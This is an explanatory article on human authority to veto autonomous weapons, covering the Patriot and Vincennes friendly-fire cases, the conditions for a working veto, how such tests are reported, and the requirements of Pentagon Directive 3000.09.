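# Human veto authority over autonomous weapons, and how its testing is reported

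## What a human veto over a weapon is and how it can be tested

A human veto over a weapon is a person's power to refuse, stop or cancel an attack that a machine has proposed or begun. Weapons have done part of the attacking by themselves since at least the Second World War. *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Scharre and Horowitz, 2015) describes a torpedo, fired by German submarines in that war, that ran straight for 400 metres and then steered towards the noise of a ship's propeller. Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that defends US Navy ships against incoming missiles, entered service in 1980. According to *Target Selection by AWS* (Sari, 2026), it searches, tracks, fires and checks whether it has destroyed the target with no operator input during the engagement. By 2015, Scharre and Horowitz had counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defensive weapons able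 to pick and attack targets under human supervision.

The usual public assurance about autonomous weapons is that a person can veto their actions. This may be true but worth little, because a veto described in the manual can fail in use if the machine ignores it, the operator has stopped checking, or the organisation's routine leaves no time to refuse. Outsiders mostly have to take the military's or the manufacturer's word that tests showed the veto works.

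### One engagement, step by step

An engagement is a chain of actions that ends in an attack. Soldiers call it a "kill chain" or a "detect-to-engage" sequence, a term also recorded by CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank. The Patriot, a US Army missile system in service since 1984 against aircraft and ballistic missiles, is a good example because the Army has published manuals for it and John Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of the system, has written candidly about its crews.

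First the radar searches a sector of sky and detects an object. The computer then turns the radar returns into a track, a running record of where the object is and how it moves, but there is not yet an attack for a human to veto.

The next step is to classify the target. According to the U.S. Army manual chapter *Patriot Air Defense System*, every target is classified as unknown, friendly or hostile, and a launch may follow if it is hostile. Disputing this label is the crew's earliest and easiest way to veto a launch. Teaching slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) list ways to do so: sending an electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer, requesting the track's flight history, or calling a radar plane.

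The computer then selects which hostile track to attack, and with which launcher. At this stage, an operator can suspend the attack on a single track. The U.S. Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1477C(MI)*, a standard for display symbols, has a mark called "engage hold" for an automatic engagement that a person or machine has suspended. It also has marks for "hold fire" and "cease fire", which either the operator or the system can impose.

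Most people who hear of human control think of authorisation. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), the Patriot fires in semi-automatic mode only after the operator authorises it, and in automatic mode unless the operator halts it. The decision may not be the operator's. Under *FM 3-01*, the U.S. Army's 2020 air defence manual, a joint force commander holds the authority to permit an engagement and can delegate it. The manual makes an exception for units that shoot down rockets and small drones, because those engagements cannot wait for permission to come down the chain of command.

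The computer then sends a launch command, the missile launches, and the radar opens a two-way data link with it. The operator can still abort the missile in flight. Many weapons don't allow this. Nobody can recall a "fire and forget" missile, so any veto has to come before launch.

### Consent mode, exception mode and full autonomy

A weapon in consent mode fires only after a person says yes. Writers often call this "human in the loop". A weapon in exception mode ("human on the loop") fires unless a person says no in time. The Patriot, a fielded missile system, can work either way with the same missiles and crew. If the crew does nothing, the missile stays in its canister in semi-automatic mode but launches in automatic mode.

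Nobody can intervene once a fully autonomous weapon has been launched, so the only veto is the decision not to launch it. The Israeli Harpy flies a search pattern over a wide area, looks for enemy radars and dives into one that fits its criteria. Scharre and Horowitz calculate from its range of 500 kilometres and top speed of 185 kilometres an hour that it can stay in the air for at least 2.7 hours. Whoever launches it does not know which radar it will hit.

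*Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* (Sharkey, 2018) divides control more finely than these modes, into five levels, with consent mode third. At the two levels above it, a person either deliberates about a target before starting any attack or chooses one from a list that the program supplies. In consent mode, the program has already picked the target and the person confirms it. So "a human approves every strike" describes a fairly limited form of control, even when it is accurate. US policy instead distinguishes weapons mainly by whether an operator selected the target, and it does not require a human in the loop, as *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) points out.

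Militaries choose exception mode mostly because engagements can be too numerous and too fast for a person to approve each one. The U.S. Army's 1997 field manual, *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, recommends "management by exception" because controllers cannot direct every engagement in a crowded sky; they are to prevent the prohibited ones and let the rest go ahead. Defense One (2025) also notes that a warship in open water has little else nearby to hit, which makes Phalanx easier to trust there than beside an airport. But in exception mode, a person must watch a machine that is nearly always right and catch the one time it is not. For that reason, JAPCC's *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, from a NATO-affiliated air power centre, favours consent except where there is almost no time.

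### Four conditions of a working veto

Hawley reports that officials would declare a Patriot under "positive human control" when that meant little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". For the warm body to stop a wrong attack, four things have to happen. The person notices the error, judges it to be one, acts in time, and the system obeys. Each depends on the ones before it, so the chance that the veto works is a product of conditional probabilities:

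P(veto works) = P(notices) × P(judges it an error, having noticed) × P(acts in time, having judged) × P(system obeys, given a timely order)

Suppose the operator notices something odd in 80 percent of wrong attacks, concludes in half of those cases that the machine is mistaken, and orders a stop in time in 70 percent of the cases that remain, and that the console carries out 95 percent of those orders. These figures are invented for illustration. The veto would then stop about 27 percent of wrong attacks (0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.95), even though the console almost always works.

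A perfect button raises the result only from 0.27 to 0.28, while improving judgement from 0.5 to 0.9 raises it to 0.48. Yet the button is the easiest part to engineer and demonstrate. Consent mode also helps. If nothing fires when time runs out, the third factor becomes 1 and the same operator stops 38 percent. However, a slow operator then also fails to stop a real incoming missile.

The factors are conditional, so a tester cannot measure each one separately under easy conditions and multiply the results. If the tester tells an operator about the fault beforehand, that operator will judge it correctly far more often than one who has only seen a flicker on the screen. The product also counts only wrong attacks, so an operator who refused every attack would score perfectly but leave the base undefended. An honest account of a veto therefore also needs to include the share of correct attacks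 that the operator wrongly stopped.

Judgement suffers from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other available evidence contradicts it. The operator may have seen that evidence and discounted it. JAPCC attributes this to saving mental effort and to a belief that the machine is the better analyst. Boredom impairs noticing. Hawley thinks that reliable supervision of a complex automated system is "an unreasonable performance expectation", since people are poor at staying vigilant for long and at keeping the wider picture in mind while a computer does the work. On the last two conditions, he adds that the Patriot's automatic mode is designed with few "decision leverage points", where an operator can influence the engagement logic without switching the mode off.

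### How many seconds there are to refuse

Time is the easiest condition to calculate. If a ship's radar detects an anti-ship missile 24 kilometres away and the missile flies at 300 metres a second, it arrives in 80 seconds. If classification takes 20 seconds and the interceptor needs 30 to reach its target, a person has 30 seconds to veto the launch. If three missiles arrive together and one operator must deal with them all, the operator has 10 seconds for each.

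These numbers are illustrative too, but the machine always needs its 50 seconds, so any cut in warning time comes out of the person's share. If the missile is detected at 15 kilometres, perhaps because it flies low, there are 50 seconds in all and none for the person. If it is detected at the original 24 kilometres but flies at 600 metres a second, there are 40 seconds, which is too few even for the machine. Ballistic missiles can allow more time. The MIT OpenCourseWare slides give flight times of six to seven minutes for one Iraqi missile and three to four for another, though a battery does not see the whole flight. At the other extreme, NAVSEA, the US Navy command that buys ships and their weapons, describes guns of the Phalanx type as built for automated responses "that exceed human reaction times". In practice, a crew's veto over such a gun is the decision whether to switch it to automatic.

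The 30 seconds are also a maximum, because in exception mode the machine may launch as soon as it has classified the track rather than wait for the last safe moment. The operator's time to refuse is then whatever delay the designer programmed, plus the flight time if the missile can be aborted after launch. Anyone who quotes a reaction time for a veto should say which of these intervals they mean.

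Short decision windows also occur outside missile defence. A 2026 article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, describes a commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike recommended by an AI system. The legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. An allied intelligence cell, whose members the commander has never met, took sixteen hours to build the picture behind the recommendation. The system is in consent mode, so the strike cannot proceed without the commander's approval, but the remaining minute leaves little time to find a mistake in the cell's work. ICRAC's *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, from a group that campaigns for limits on robot weapons, predict that operators with limited time to veto will suppress doubt and look for evidence that confirms the target.

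### What different kinds of test can show

People use the word "test" for at least five different activities, and they bear on the four conditions very unequally.

A thought experiment is reasoning about an imagined case, such as what a weapon would do if its data link failed just before the abort order went out. It takes little effort and can expose a flaw in a design, but it doesn't show how often the flaw would matter or whether any machine has ever behaved that way.

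In a wargame, people play commanders and staff in a scripted conflict while umpires or rules decide the results. It can show how officers divide authority and when they are tempted to switch to automatic, although the players know that nobody will die. The weapon is usually absent, so a wargame provides little evidence of whether the system follows commands.

A computer simulation replaces the weapon, the target and often the operator with code. Analysts can run it thousands of times, which makes it useful for studying timing and the handling of many simultaneous tracks. But if a programmer sets the simulated operator to notice 80 percent of errors, more runs will not show that real operators notice only 40 percent. Putting a real crew at a simulated console gives much better evidence of how well people notice and judge errors, provided the crew does not know when the fault is coming.

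Developmental testing is done by or for the developer to find out whether a system meets its specification. It provides strong evidence on the fourth condition, because engineers can send the abort order a hundred times and count how often the missile aborts. The evidence on the first two conditions is weak, since the people at the console tend to know the system very well and may have written the test plan.

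Operational testing, in which ordinary military users operate the system under realistic conditions, is the kind that can examine all four conditions together. It is also expensive, so there are few runs. The Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, which Congress created in 1983 to judge weapons independently, reported that the Patriot engaged all five targets in the operational test of a software version called PDB-8. A system that succeeded only 55 percent of the time would still do that about one time in twenty. More important for a veto, the office also found that training remained inadequate to prepare operators for complex engagements, as it had been in tests of three earlier versions.

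Counting targets hit measures whether the crew and machine fire when they should. Testing a veto requires trials in which the crew should refuse to fire, such as when the target is a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder or a track that doesn't correspond to a real object. Testers have to plant these cases because the machine's own errors may be too rare to appear in a short test. If a machine errs once in 200 engagements, a test of ten has about a 5 percent chance of including an error. But planting many cases makes the crew more suspicious than they would be in an ordinary week, which makes the veto look more effective than it is.

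### The test record

An outsider sees none of this directly and depends on what others publish, and those others have interests. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air defence systems, cites a House of Lords committee report in which defence companies "play up" the autonomy of their products in marketing and play it down when international bodies scrutinise them. A claim about a test is therefore only as good as its test record, the facts that let an outsider judge it:

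- who ran the test, and whether they had a stake in the result;
- what they tested: a fielded weapon, a prototype, a simulator or an idea, and in which mode;
- how many runs there were, and in how many of them the right answer was to refuse;
- what the operator could do, at which step and with how many seconds;
- what happened, including the refusals that came too late and the correct attacks that somebody stopped;
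- where the documentation is, and who can read it.

Classification can keep the public from judging a test's results. For the Patriot test, the public knows the number of targets (five), the criticism of training, and that there were shortfalls in effectiveness, survivability and cybersecurity. The details of those shortfalls are secret, and the full report on the results, which DOT&E issued in April 2018, is classified.

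## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first weeks of the 2003 Iraq war, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado on the night of 22 March and a US Navy F/A-18 in early April, killing all three airmen aboard. Between the two shootdowns, a Patriot radar locked on to a US Air Force F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and fired on it, hurting nobody. Soldiers had the power to stop both fatal attacks. Enough information is public to reconstruct why they didn't, although the Army's inquiry reports are classified and the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, released only a summary of its study.

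### The Tornado

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF's inquiry into the loss of the Tornado, the second of a pair returning from a mission over Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. A Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when its radar picked up the aircraft. The screen showed it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for the battery. The battery sent an IFF ("identification friend or foe") challenge, but the aircraft's transponder did not answer. The rules of engagement let a battery defend itself against such a missile, so the crew fired. The Patriot hit the Tornado at about 18,000 feet, just after the pilot began his descent.

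Several things had gone wrong before the Patriot crew saw the Tornado on their screen. The Patriot's computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other signs, including a missing IFF reply. Its criteria were based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide and were so broad that a Tornado coming in to land met them. The inquiry thought that criteria based on the known Iraqi threat would have been much tighter. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and could not see the wider air picture. The Ministry's report uses "autonomous" to mean that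 the battery was working in isolation, not that the weapon fired by itself.

It is harder to establish which mode the Patriot was in. The Ministry's summary doesn't name the mode. According to it, the crew launched the missile and a delay in firing would probably have saved the aircraft, which suggests that a person decided to fire. But Hawley attributes both shootdowns to the Army's reliance on automatic mode, in which the Patriot fires unless someone stops it, and the Defense Science Board calls the operating protocol "largely automatic". The mode may have made little difference with this crew, which was trained to "trust the Patriot system", because an operator who approves every launch gives the same result as automatic mode.

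The sources also disagree about how long the crew had to decide. The Ministry of Defence gives about one minute, while Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, a report on the Army's programme for fitting equipment to soldiers, gives less than 10 seconds. The two figures may cover different intervals, but neither source defines the interval it used. If the Ministry's figure is right, the crew had time to wait. Waiting would probably have prevented the shootdown, because the computer would have stopped classifying the Tornado as a missile as its flight path changed.

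A working veto has four conditions, and this one failed on noticing the error, because nothing on the display contradicted the missile symbol. The IFF silence seemed to confirm the symbol, but the computer had already used it to classify the track, so anyone who treated it as independent evidence was counting it twice. The crew's judgement would have been weak anyway, because their training had covered generic threats and not false alarms. Only more time might have exposed the mistake, but the doctrine was to react quickly and engage early. The crew did not refuse the engagement, so the incident did not test whether the system would have obeyed a refusal.

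*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement. The crew's compliance points to a fault in the rules, which the British inquiry listed among the causes because they were not robust enough to keep a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft in self-defence.

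### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. Hawley writes that units left the Patriot in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. The computer could still select a target, but no launcher would fire until someone returned it to "ready".

About ten days later, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Hawley attributes the false track to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, explains that Patriot radars could generate such "ghost tracks" when they stood close together and followed the same aircraft. To prepare for an engagement, the tactical director, who supervised several batteries from the battalion's command post, ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries were still in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, which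 he had either forgotten or never known, and the first available launcher fired a PAC-3. This missile switches on its own seeker for the final approach and destroys its target by colliding with it. The seeker searched for a ballistic missile but found the F/A-18 instead. Hawley doubts that the launch crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The standby arrangement was an improvised consent mode, but it was seriously flawed because people consented to a launcher rather than a target. One order about readiness therefore approved whatever the computer had already selected. In an ordinary consent mode, the missile would have stayed in its canister, at least for the moment, because the director wanted to get ready first. Nobody seems to have noticed that the track was false, so the first condition failed here as well. The fourth failed in an unusual way, since the system carried out the order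 exactly, but the order's effect was not what the man who gave it intended.

The tactical director had one more chance to refuse, by aborting the missile in flight. An Army board of inquiry decided that the evidence available after launch was enough to justify an abort, and recommended a reprimand for the director. Hawley considers this hindsight bias, and thinks the crews in both incidents did what the Army had trained them to do. The board's evidence is secret, so outsiders cannot resolve the disagreement. But even if the board was right, the director would have had to recognise that the target was a ghost and order an abort during the missile's flight, just after discovering that he had launched it.

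### What the Army knew before the war

Both weaknesses were known before the war. The Defense Science Board found that the encrypted IFF mode "performed very poorly" in Iraq and that many training exercises had already shown this. It was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. Hawley, who reviewed test documents going back about 20 years, reports that a series of operational tests had also shown that the Patriot's software misclassified tracks. Later software upgrades only partly fixed the problem, and operators' training and procedures did not cover it. Crews went to war believing that the system would not mistake an aircraft for a missile.

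The developers had assumed that operators would compensate for the software's classification errors, but Hawley found that no test had ever checked this. The Army classed soldiers' performance under "supportability", along with things like maintenance, and evaluators gathered much of their evidence on it through questionnaires and interviews. When a test did expose a human problem, the usual response was to call it an isolated training issue to be fixed later, and most of these problems were never fixed.

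The Army had some reason for confidence. In 2003 the Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. The Defense Science Board judged eight of those engagements successes and the ninth a probable one, and called the Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and US Patriots wrongly shot down two aircraft, or one per 20,500 sorties. At that rate, a test with 100 friendly flights would have had about a half percent chance of producing even one wrongful shootdown. Because there were so few real missiles, however, the two shootdowns made up 18 percent of the 11 engagements by US Patriots. An operator who saw the system preparing to fire should have thought there was nearly a one in five chance that it was wrong, but crews were not taught this in training.

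Misclassification seems to have been much more common than the two shootdowns imply, since it occurred repeatedly in tests far smaller than a war. Most such errors presumably never led to a launch.

### Why supervising is harder than operating

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep crews vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley's team spent that summer and autumn reading the inquiry documents, interviewing people and watching crews train. The team concluded that the Army had given operators a new and harder job but was still preparing them for the old one.

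An operator who works a system by hand builds up a picture of the situation by making one decision after another. Hawley explains that when a computer takes over those decisions, the operator has less to do but more indicators to watch, and gradually loses the feel of the system. Such an operator notices abnormal events later and takes longer to regain control. Yet these are the cases left to people, because the Patriot's engagement software is "brittle", meaning that it copes with clear situations but not with ambiguous ones. Automation also removes the easy cases on which an operator could practise. The operator has to understand the machine's logic as well as the battle. The tactical director's order, for example, would have been sensible with the batteries in semi-automatic mode.

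Hawley concludes that crews need more training, and a different kind, as systems become more automated. The Army's inquiry had criticised Patriot training for its "rote drills", which taught crews to carry out a sequence quickly and correctly. Hawley wanted crews to work through difficult cases, with experts correcting them, until they could tell when to trust the system. That takes years in the same job. But after the 1991 Gulf War, in which the Patriot seemed to have done well, the Army had shortened training and used less experienced crews. Hawley calls an automated weapon operated by such a crew "a de facto fully automated system", even if the manual puts humans in control.

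Hawley is not a neutral witness, because he had warned the Army about automatic mode in an unpublished paper in 1992. He recalls with some satisfaction that a member of the investigating team told him the paper had predicted everything, and he may have been quick to see his theory in the shootdowns. But the Defense Science Board, which finished its work in June 2004, four months before Hawley's team first reported, also blamed an automatic protocol and operators who trusted the software. The British inquiry had pointed to the lack of practice with false alarms. Psychologists have also measured automation bias in laboratories, so the theory has support beyond the Patriot.

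Better training may not be enough. Hawley says he no longer knows what "adequately trained" means for someone who supervises a nearly autonomous weapon. If no realistic amount of training makes a person reliable in that role, the remedy is to restrict automatic mode to the situations that need it. His example is a mass attack by ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people who tried to approve each shot. His early work on the Patriot had supported such a restriction, and when the Army first fielded the system, it told units not to use automatic mode. The Army gradually became less cautious because of the successes claimed in 1991.

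### The Vincennes and the case for more human control

The Defense Science Board recommended "more operator involvement and control" after the Patriot shootdowns, but a crew with a good deal of control had made a much worse mistake 15 years earlier. In July 1988, the USS Vincennes, a US Navy cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner that its crew had mistaken for an F-14 fighter. All 290 people aboard died.

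The ship had Aegis, a combat system that could automate most of an engagement, but people made the decision to fire. They made it about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar, several times as long as the Patriot crew had. According to Ding's account of the Navy's inquiry, Aegis correctly showed that the aircraft was climbing, as an airliner would after take-off. The crew reported that it was descending towards the ship.

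The Navy and Congress blamed this on stress and "scenario fulfillment", in which people who expect an attack misread the evidence to fit that expectation. Ding prefers explanations based on the display. It did not indicate whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so during a battle operators had to compare altitudes taken at different times, in their heads or on scratch pads. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with forerunners of Aegis, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. Another possible cause is that the computer changed the airliner's track number without alerting anyone and gave the old number to a US Navy aircraft landing on a carrier. Anyone who then asked for the old number would have received the altitude of a plane that really was descending. A third explanation is that someone read out the shrinking distance to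 the aircraft as its altitude. None of these competing explanations is certain.

Testing had not prepared the crews either. A report by the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, came out three weeks after the shootdown but drew on earlier interviews. It found that crews in Aegis trials could work out the direction, timing and type of incoming threats beforehand, partly because aircraft left the area just before a test began. Such a trial gives little evidence of whether a crew can recognise an aircraft it should not shoot down.

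The reply is right about one of the Patriot shootdowns and doubtful about the other. A requirement to approve each target would probably have stopped the launch that killed the F/A-18's pilot, though the tactical director might have approved the ghost track a few seconds later. It would have done little for the Tornado, because the Patriot crew had their own reasons to fire as well as the machine's recommendation. On the Vincennes, people had authority, minutes to decide and a correct reading from the machine, but still failed the second condition, judgement. More control helps where the person has an independent way to tell whether the machine is right.

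### What the Army changed

The quickest change came after the F/A-18 shootdown, when the Air Force, which controlled the Patriot units' operations, withdrew the crews' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask for permission, so this nearly removed the Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so the policy went untested. In 2017 the Air Force still held the authority for every Patriot shot.

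The Army also turned the standby workaround into a proper control called Weapon Safe, which requires the operator to consent explicitly before the system engages a track (Hawley, *Not by widgets alone*, 2011). This fixes the flaw that killed the F/A-18's pilot. The Army added oversight of engagement decisions from outside the two-person control van, put incidents like those of 2003 into its training, and taught crews how to question the computer's classification. It did not make the training much longer, and it kept moving people to other posts before they were proficient.

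The Army later tested a major software upgrade, after a training period that ran until the summer of 2006. Hawley, whose team took part as evaluators, reports that friendly-fire engagements like those in Iraq were still "all-too-frequent". The crews had arrived poorly prepared, and the testers rewrote events to suit the crews' abilities, which made the results less informative. The request to release the software to units nevertheless included an assurance that all was well and mostly ignored these problems. One reason is that the Army's evaluator had no power to demand that the commands responsible for training produce a plan to correct such problems, whereas a programme manager must produce one when a test finds a hardware fault.

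### Friendly fire since then

The closest parallel since 2003 came on 22 December 2024, when the USS Gettysburg, a cruiser of the same class as the Vincennes, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea and narrowly missed another. Nobody died. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the ship had mistaken the jet for an incoming missile, the same mistake as in both Patriot cases. In its summary of the investigation, the US Navy blames too little joint training with the carrier group, poor cohesion across the group and a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, the Navy's term for shipmates speaking up when they see a mistake. The full 152-page report also describes a long pattern of equipment failures, according to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025).

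Two incidents in 2026, both during the US conflict with Iran, are weaker evidence about automated weapons. On 2 March, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) announced that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot down three American F-15Es by mistake. Later reports, summarised in AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, pointed to the pilot of a Kuwaiti fighter who was responding to Iranian drones, rather than the ground-based missile system many people had assumed, though CENTCOM had not publicly confirmed this. On 4 December, an American F-16 pilot ejected near the Strait of Hormuz because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft", according to a preliminary assessment quoted in Slayton's *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect targeting’* (2026). CENTCOM has not said what part, if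 any, automation played in the targeting, and its full investigation is still under way.

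## Pentagon Directive 3000.09 and what it requires of human judgment

The Patriot crews of 2003 followed rules for a single weapon, but in November 2012 the Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, a policy for every weapon that does part of the attacking by itself. A directive is an internal order that binds the whole Department of Defense, including the armed forces. It isn't a law, so the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. The original text, the department's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), stood for ten years with only administrative changes. In January 2023 Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary, approved the latest published version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

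Directive 3000.09 imposes duties on designers and testers, and requires senior officials to approve some autonomous weapons. Neither version requires a human to approve every attack or contains the phrase "in the loop", though people often cite the directive as such a rule. In June 2026, for example, an unnamed official told NOTUS for *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop".

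### Who selects the target

The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage ...". A weapon is semi-autonomous if its designers intend it to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The software of a semi-autonomous weapon may still find, track and identify objects, rank them, time the shot and steer the munition to impact, provided that the operator decides what to attack.

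Under the directive, a weapon can be autonomous even if a person is able to stop it. A Patriot in automatic mode is autonomous even with a crew supervising at the console, and the directive calls such a weapon "operator-supervised". Exception mode therefore counts as autonomous in US policy, while consent mode normally counts as semi-autonomous. The 2023 text made the status of consent mode slightly less certain. In 2012 "target selection" meant determining that a target is to be engaged, which a person does in consent mode by approving it. It now means identifying a target for engagement, and a computer that proposes a target has arguably done that already. But the definition of a semi-autonomous weapon still lets software cue targets to an operator, so consent mode probably qualifies.

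A more useful change in 2023 was to define a "specific target group", which can be a particular formation of enemy tanks but not a model of tank. An operator who tells a drone to attack any tank of a certain model has therefore not selected a target, so the drone is autonomous. The 2012 text left this open, and a programme manager could have argued that naming the model counted as selecting a target.

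The semi-autonomous class also includes missiles whose seekers switch on after launch, if the crew's procedures make it likely that only the selected target will be in the seeker's field of view. Whether the missile hits the target a human selected then depends on those procedures working. In 2003, a PAC-3 missile launched at a false radar track hit a Navy F/A-18 instead.

The directive excludes some systems, including mines, cyber weapons, unarmed platforms and, since 2023, any autonomous system that is not itself a weapon system. This last exclusion appears to cover software that recommends targets to people who then attack them with another weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, proposes closing this gap by treating the software-driven kill chain as a weapon system.

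### What designers must provide

The directive's central requirement is that a weapon's design allow a commander or operator to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This does not guarantee that anybody will exercise that judgment. Because commanders count as well as operators, the relevant judgment may be a decision made hours earlier to send the weapon into an area. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, explains that the phrase means broad human involvement in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, not manual control.

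The directive also requires that trained operators be able to understand the interface readily. The system must give them "transparent feedback" on its status and clear procedures to activate and deactivate its functions. The 2023 version adds that an interface might do this by showing which actions the operator must perform and which the system will. Such a display would have helped the Patriot tactical director who ordered launchers to "ready" without realising that the batteries were in automatic mode.

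The weapon must also complete an engagement within the timeframe the commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. In 2023 the Pentagon extended this requirement to geographic area and other operational limits. The requirement is a sort of advance veto, because the machine has to stop at a boundary that a person set, even if nobody is watching. It helps only with errors that cross the boundary, so it would not stop a weapon from attacking the wrong truck inside the right area at the right time.

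These duties only partly secure the four conditions of a working veto. Status feedback helps an operator notice an error, and training and an understandable interface help the operator judge it. The deactivation procedures concern whether the system obeys, but the directive does not require them to work after launch, so a weapon that an operator can switch off only on the ground might comply. The requirement is stricter for weapons that use AI, because the department's AI principles, which the 2023 text incorporates, call for the ability to disengage or deactivate "deployed systems" that behave in unintended ways.

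Directive 3000.09 is weakest on the timing of human intervention. The closest thing to a time limit is in its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, whose operators must be able to intervene "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The definition sets no minimum number of seconds and allows some damage. If an operator stops an automatic gun after its first wrong burst, the weapon may still have met the definition, depending on what the burst hit and who decides what damage is acceptable.

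### When communications fail

An operator can't veto an attack when the radio link is down, and enemies try hard to jam drones. To address this, the 2012 directive required designers of semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to ensure that, if communications degraded or failed, the weapon would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. A drone could finish attacking the tank its operator had chosen, but could not select and attack another.

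The 2023 text does not include the 2012 rule. This matters less than it seems for a drone designed to find and attack targets on its own when jammed, because the 2012 rule was a condition for avoiding senior review, not an absolute ban. Senior officials could have approved the drone in 2012, and they still can. Under the current text, it needs their approval because it has an autonomous mode.

The deletion matters more for accidents. Suppose designers intend a drone to wait for its operator, but a software fault makes it attack an unselected truck when the link drops. Testers could check compliance with the 2012 rule directly by cutting the link a hundred times and confirming that the drone never attacked an unselected target. The 2023 text still requires designers to minimise failures, and its definition of failure lists degraded communications as a cause. Because the drone cannot ask for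 instructions with the link down, it must also end any engagement that departs from its operator's intentions. A careful tester would derive the same hundred trials from these general duties, but a careless one could more easily omit them.

### Verification and testing

Both versions of the directive require "rigorous" verification and validation, which means checking that a system meets its specification and that the specification suits the job. They also require realistic developmental and operational testing against adversaries who adapt, and an analysis of unanticipated behaviour. Since 2023 these requirements have formally applied however the Pentagon buys the weapon, including through fast-track programmes. Before a weapon that needs senior review enters service, testers must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

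Human Rights Watch, which campaigns for a treaty against autonomous weapons, objected in its review of the 2023 text that the Pentagon had weakened the purpose of testing. The 2012 directive required tests to "ensure" that weapons worked as anticipated, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence". The new wording is more accurate, because no test can guarantee that a weapon will work. Even if a missile aborts on command in 100 out of 100 trials, its true failure rate could still be about 3 percent, since a missile with that failure rate would pass all 100 trials about one time in twenty. But "sufficient" is meaningless without a stated level of confidence, and the directive doesn't give one.

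The directive's rules on retesting are especially relevant to vetoes. They refer to a weapon's "operating states", such as standby or ready, and to a matrix showing which state can follow which. A new or revised state requires further testing, and changes to the matrix may require a new operational test of the whole system. The Army made this sort of change in 2003 when it improvised a standby arrangement, which failed at the transition from standby to ready. The 2012 text required testing of every later change and made repeat software tests compulsory, but the 2023 text calls for "appropriate" testing and leaves more to the operational test office, which the Pentagon has since cut back.

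### Which weapons need senior review

The 2023 directive includes a flowchart for deciding whether a weapon needs approval from the top of the department. Its opening question has two parts: whether an earlier senior approval already covers the weapon, and whether its developers intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous system. A yes to either sends the weapon down the ordinary acquisition route. The remaining questions pick out three exempt kinds of autonomous weapon:

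- operator-supervised weapons that defend staffed installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, meaning attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one by one;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

Every other autonomous weapon needs approval before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition must also approve fielding. A working group of officials from across the department, created in 2023, supports them.

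For most programmes, "formal development" begins after the preliminary design review, when engineers have already settled much of the design. "Fielding" means operational use and excludes tests, exercises and experiments. A service can therefore build a prototype and fly it for some time before any senior official has to ask how a person would stop it.

The exemption for defensive weapons exists because they are used when people have the least time to react. It seems to cover a Patriot defending an airbase in automatic mode and a ship's Phalanx. Both exemptions for supervised defence apply only to weapons that attack "materiel" targets, which means equipment rather than people, but equipment can have people inside it, as the Tornado did. An exempt weapon is exempt only from review by senior officials and must still meet the directive's design and testing requirements.

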